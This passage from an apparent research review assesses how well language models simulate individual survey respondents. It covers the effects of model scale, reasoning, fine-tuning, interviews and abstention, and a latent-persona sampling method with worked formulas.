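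Stronger models have not reliably produced better simulations of individuals. Ahn, Mao and Lee scored the mega-study's predictions from GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Their de-meaned R² ranged from 2.19 to 3.44 percent, below GPT-4.1's 4.44 percent. Telling GPT-4.1 to reason step by step did not raise its score. In the same task from the Dutch panel, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by at most 3.1 percentage points when given the same information about each person.

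In the German panel, reasoning did raise the average correlation, by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, but it made no clear difference for Ministral 3. Accuracy hardly changed. Reasoning may help a model combine several answers from a long record, but the mega-study suggests that it does not do so reliably.

A newer model can also give more stereotyped answers. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the demographics, party and ideology of American survey respondents. With GPT-6.1-Sol, opinions on unrelated issues were 4.65 times as strongly correlated as among the real respondents, and party explained 7.56 times as much of the variance. For the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, the ratios on the same survey were 1.73 and 3.18. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, since GPT-6.1-Sol answered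 all the questions together and Qwen answered them one at a time.

These tests don't cover the strongest current models with full records and new questions. In Psych-201, short interviews with personal facts helped base models no more than tuned ones, even though assistant training makes models worse at predicting people.

### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning can teach a model how people's records relate to their answers, which GPT-4.1 may not have known. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers to the Twin-2K-500 survey, then tested it on the mega-study's new questions. Toubia and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini more lightly, on the records and answers of 500 people. Ahn, Mao and Lee compared both fine-tuned models with their untuned versions.

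| | Mega-study, untuned | Mega-study, fine-tuned | Twin-2K-500, untuned | Twin-2K-500, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal recovered | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation of simulated and real item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error of item means, in points | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

In the mega-study, fine-tuning raised the spread of the simulated answers from 63 to 93 percent of the real spread, but the model became worse at predicting who would answer what. A check for flattening alone would have missed this. At that spread, the model would need a correlation above about 0.47 with the real answers to predict them better than the item mean does, but the 1.71 points of recovered signal correspond to a correlation of only about 0.13.

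The model also became worse at predicting the average answer, so the training did not simply trade individual accuracy for a more realistic population. Peng and colleagues report that the model followed instructions less well afterward. These two attempts are therefore weak evidence about what more careful fine-tuning could achieve.

A much larger attempt, described in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), used SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments. On studies absent from its training data, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B came 26 percent closer to the real distributions of answers than the untuned model. When it had trained on some of a study's experimental conditions, the improvement on the other conditions was 71 percent.

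Ahn, Mao and Lee tested how well the fine-tuned models predicted individual participants. One version was trained directly on real answers, and another was trained to favor real answers over alternatives (preference optimization). The table gives de-meaned R².

| Model | 170 studies used in training | 40 held-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Trained by preference optimization | 3.65% | 1.83% |
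| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

On the held-out studies, the fine-tuned models did no better than GPT-4o-mini, and sometimes did worse. The high score on the training studies may be partly due to the model memorizing the answers it trained on. The version trained on real answers also predicted item means far better for the training studies (a correlation of 0.905) than for the held-out ones (0.496). What it learned about individuals did not carry over to new questions.

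Training can work better when the new task resembles the old one. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on people's past behaviour improved predictions of their later actions. It also cites Centaur's success with new participants and experiments. Kim and Lee's system also did much better on questions that other people had already answered.

Training a model to play characters better can make flattening worse. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models answer a personality questionnaire as 1,144 invented people, each described by 26 attributes. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on literary characters gave the middle answer 83.7 percent of the time. The fine-tuning reduced the number of answer options the model effectively used, out of five, from 3.36 to 1.36, compared with 3.69 among real people. Similar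 fine-tuning reduced the number for a Qwen model from 3.23 to 2.35.

The models that followed the assigned traits most faithfully tended to exaggerate them. Whenever the assigned and simulated trait levels had a rank correlation above 0.9, simulated people assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations. People sorted by a trait differ on it far more than most human groups do, so Xiao and colleagues' benchmark of two standard deviations for a huge difference between groups is too strict here. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1 times the standard deviation within each third. The differences in these models were still well above that, and one model reached 13.7.

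### Better interviews and further questions

An interview can give a model evidence that fixed survey answers lack, such as a person's reasons for a view and the limits of that view. Park and colleagues found that accuracy on the General Social Survey with interviews was halfway between that of a constant answer and that of participants' own retest. The relevance of an interview may matter more than its length. In HugAgent, models predicted changes of mind hardly better from full interviews than from the first few answers.

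Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, wrote 32 interview questions, such as what kind of student the person was in school, to bring out the Big Five personality traits. The 357 people who completed the interview took 34 minutes on average. Seven models then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The models' answers correlated with the people's own at 0.43 to 0.52 on average, about as well as GPT-4o's did when it was given two-hour interviews about people's lives.

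In an earlier trial of the interview questions, doctoral students read the transcripts and rated the interviewees' personalities. Their ratings correlated with the interviewees' own at an average of 0.36, which is typical of how well people judge others. The models may therefore be about as good as a human reader, though the interviewees in the trial were different people. But the interview was designed around the five traits the questionnaire measures, so these results don't show how well it would predict views on cameras.

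When the record doesn't cover a question, researchers can go back and ask the person. In Twin-2K-500, people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones far better than their simulations did. But once researchers have asked the woman about the cameras, they no longer need to simulate her answer. A simulation is useful only if asking a few extra questions improves its answers to many others.

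Choosing those questions well is difficult. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the questions in the German panel by how evenly people's answers were spread across the options, on the theory that questions with more evenly spread answers reveal more about individuals. Records built from the top-ranked questions did no better than records of the same size built from randomly chosen questions. A question's relevance to what the simulation must predict may matter more. No published study appears to have used a simulation to choose what to ask the real person next.

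### Declining to answer

A simulation could also decline to answer when the record doesn't support an answer. Most prompts don't allow this, and permission to decline may not be enough. *Twin Worlds* (2026) notes that even large models often fail to decline appropriately. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that large models tend to give wrong answers when the text supplied to them is insufficient, while small ones sometimes decline even when it is sufficient. A model's stated confidence is not a reliable signal either.

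That evidence concerns factual questions. The task is probably harder with simulated people, because the model can nearly always find something in a long record that seems relevant. The woman's distrust of government is relevant to the question about cameras, but it isn't enough to determine her answer.

Researchers can make the decision for the model instead. They could ask a small sample of real people a new question, and use the rest of the simulations only if these people's answers match those of their simulations well enough. In Twin-2K-500, this rule might keep the ten policy items and reject most of the 29 others. Researchers should report both how many questions the simulations answered and how accurate the answers were, because a simulation can look excellent if it answers only easy questions.

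Researchers can run another check without collecting new human answers, by replacing the person's record with other people's. If the simulated answer usually stays the same, the simulation is not using the record for that question and should decline to answer. A changed answer is less informative, because a caricature also depends on the record.

### Several possible people from one record

When a record leaves an answer open, a model could describe several people who fit the record instead of settling on one. Each would have definite views that stay the same from question to question. Bang and colleagues use part of this idea in Latent-Predisposition Personas, a method for simulating a survey population.

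They start from a respondent's demographic facts, party and ideology, then add three kinds of invented but fixed characteristics:

- a high, medium or low level of interest in politics
- the importance of six values, such as tradition and security
- on each issue, whether the person is more liberal or more conservative than others with similar politics

The last of these depends on interest in politics. Highly interested people receive no deviations from their party's line, while those with little interest depart from it on most issues. This reflects a long-standing finding that people who follow politics closely hold the most consistent political opinions.

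The model reads the description and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Bang and colleagues then sharpen these probabilities, so that the same simulated person usually gives the same answer twice. If p is the original probability of an option, its new probability is proportional to

p^(1/τ),

with τ = 0.15. An option that was twice as likely as another becomes about 100 times as likely. Finally, they adjust the answers so that the totals for Democrats, independents and Republicans match those of a separate human sample.

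The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B on a 14-question survey. Correlation error measures how far the correlations between simulated opinions differ from those between real opinions. Reliability measures how consistently the simulated people answer when asked twice, relative to real people.

| | Correlation error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Demographic profiles | 1.65 | 0.52 |
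| Demographic profiles, sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | 1.68 | 0.95 |

Simulations based on ordinary demographic profiles have a similar correlation error, but only because their answers are partly random, which weakens the excessive correlations between opinions. When Bang and colleagues made these simulations as consistent as people, the error rose to 2.54. With the added characteristics, the simulated people were consistent without all following the same party line. At equal reliability, the method had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys.

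The method does not improve the simulation of individuals, and Bang and colleagues do not claim that it does. They draw the added characteristics at random, without using any of the respondent's own answers. If two women have the same demographic profile and the method makes one of them more hostile to surveillance, it is a matter of chance whether she is the right one. The simulated population is more realistic, but each member may still differ from the real person she or he represents.

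Researchers could extend the method to individuals by keeping only characteristics that fit the person's record. For a possible person h, the weight would be

weight(h) ∝ P(h) × P(record | h),

where P(h) is how common such people are and P(record | h) is how likely they would be to give the recorded answers. No published study appears to have drawn several whole people from one real person's record in this way.

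With the woman's record, the draws might include someone who objects mainly to long storage and would answer 60 to the camera question, someone who fears police misuse and would answer 40, and someone who rejects all state surveillance and would answer 5. If they are equally likely, the best single guess is their average, 35. But because the answers range from 5 to 60, a town council should not treat 35 as her opinion.

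Using just one of these draws would make individual predictions worse. Let V be the variance of the answers among people with the same record. The best guess has an average squared error of V, and a single random draw has an error of 2V. The average of n independent draws has an error of

V(1 + 1/n),

so ten draws would come within 10 percent of the best guess. This holds only if the draws vary as much as real people with that record do. A model that exaggerates how closely opinions go together would give too little weight to unusual combinations. After a few conservative answers in the record, for example, it might discard every version of the person who disagrees with conservatives about policing, which would bring back the stereotype.

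Researchers can test the draws against real answers. If the middle 80 percent of the draws contains the real answer for far fewer than 80 percent of people, the possible people are too similar to one another. Researchers could also use the draws to choose what to ask next. The three versions of the woman give the same answers to everything in her record, but they would respond differently if asked what worries her most about the state holding information about her.
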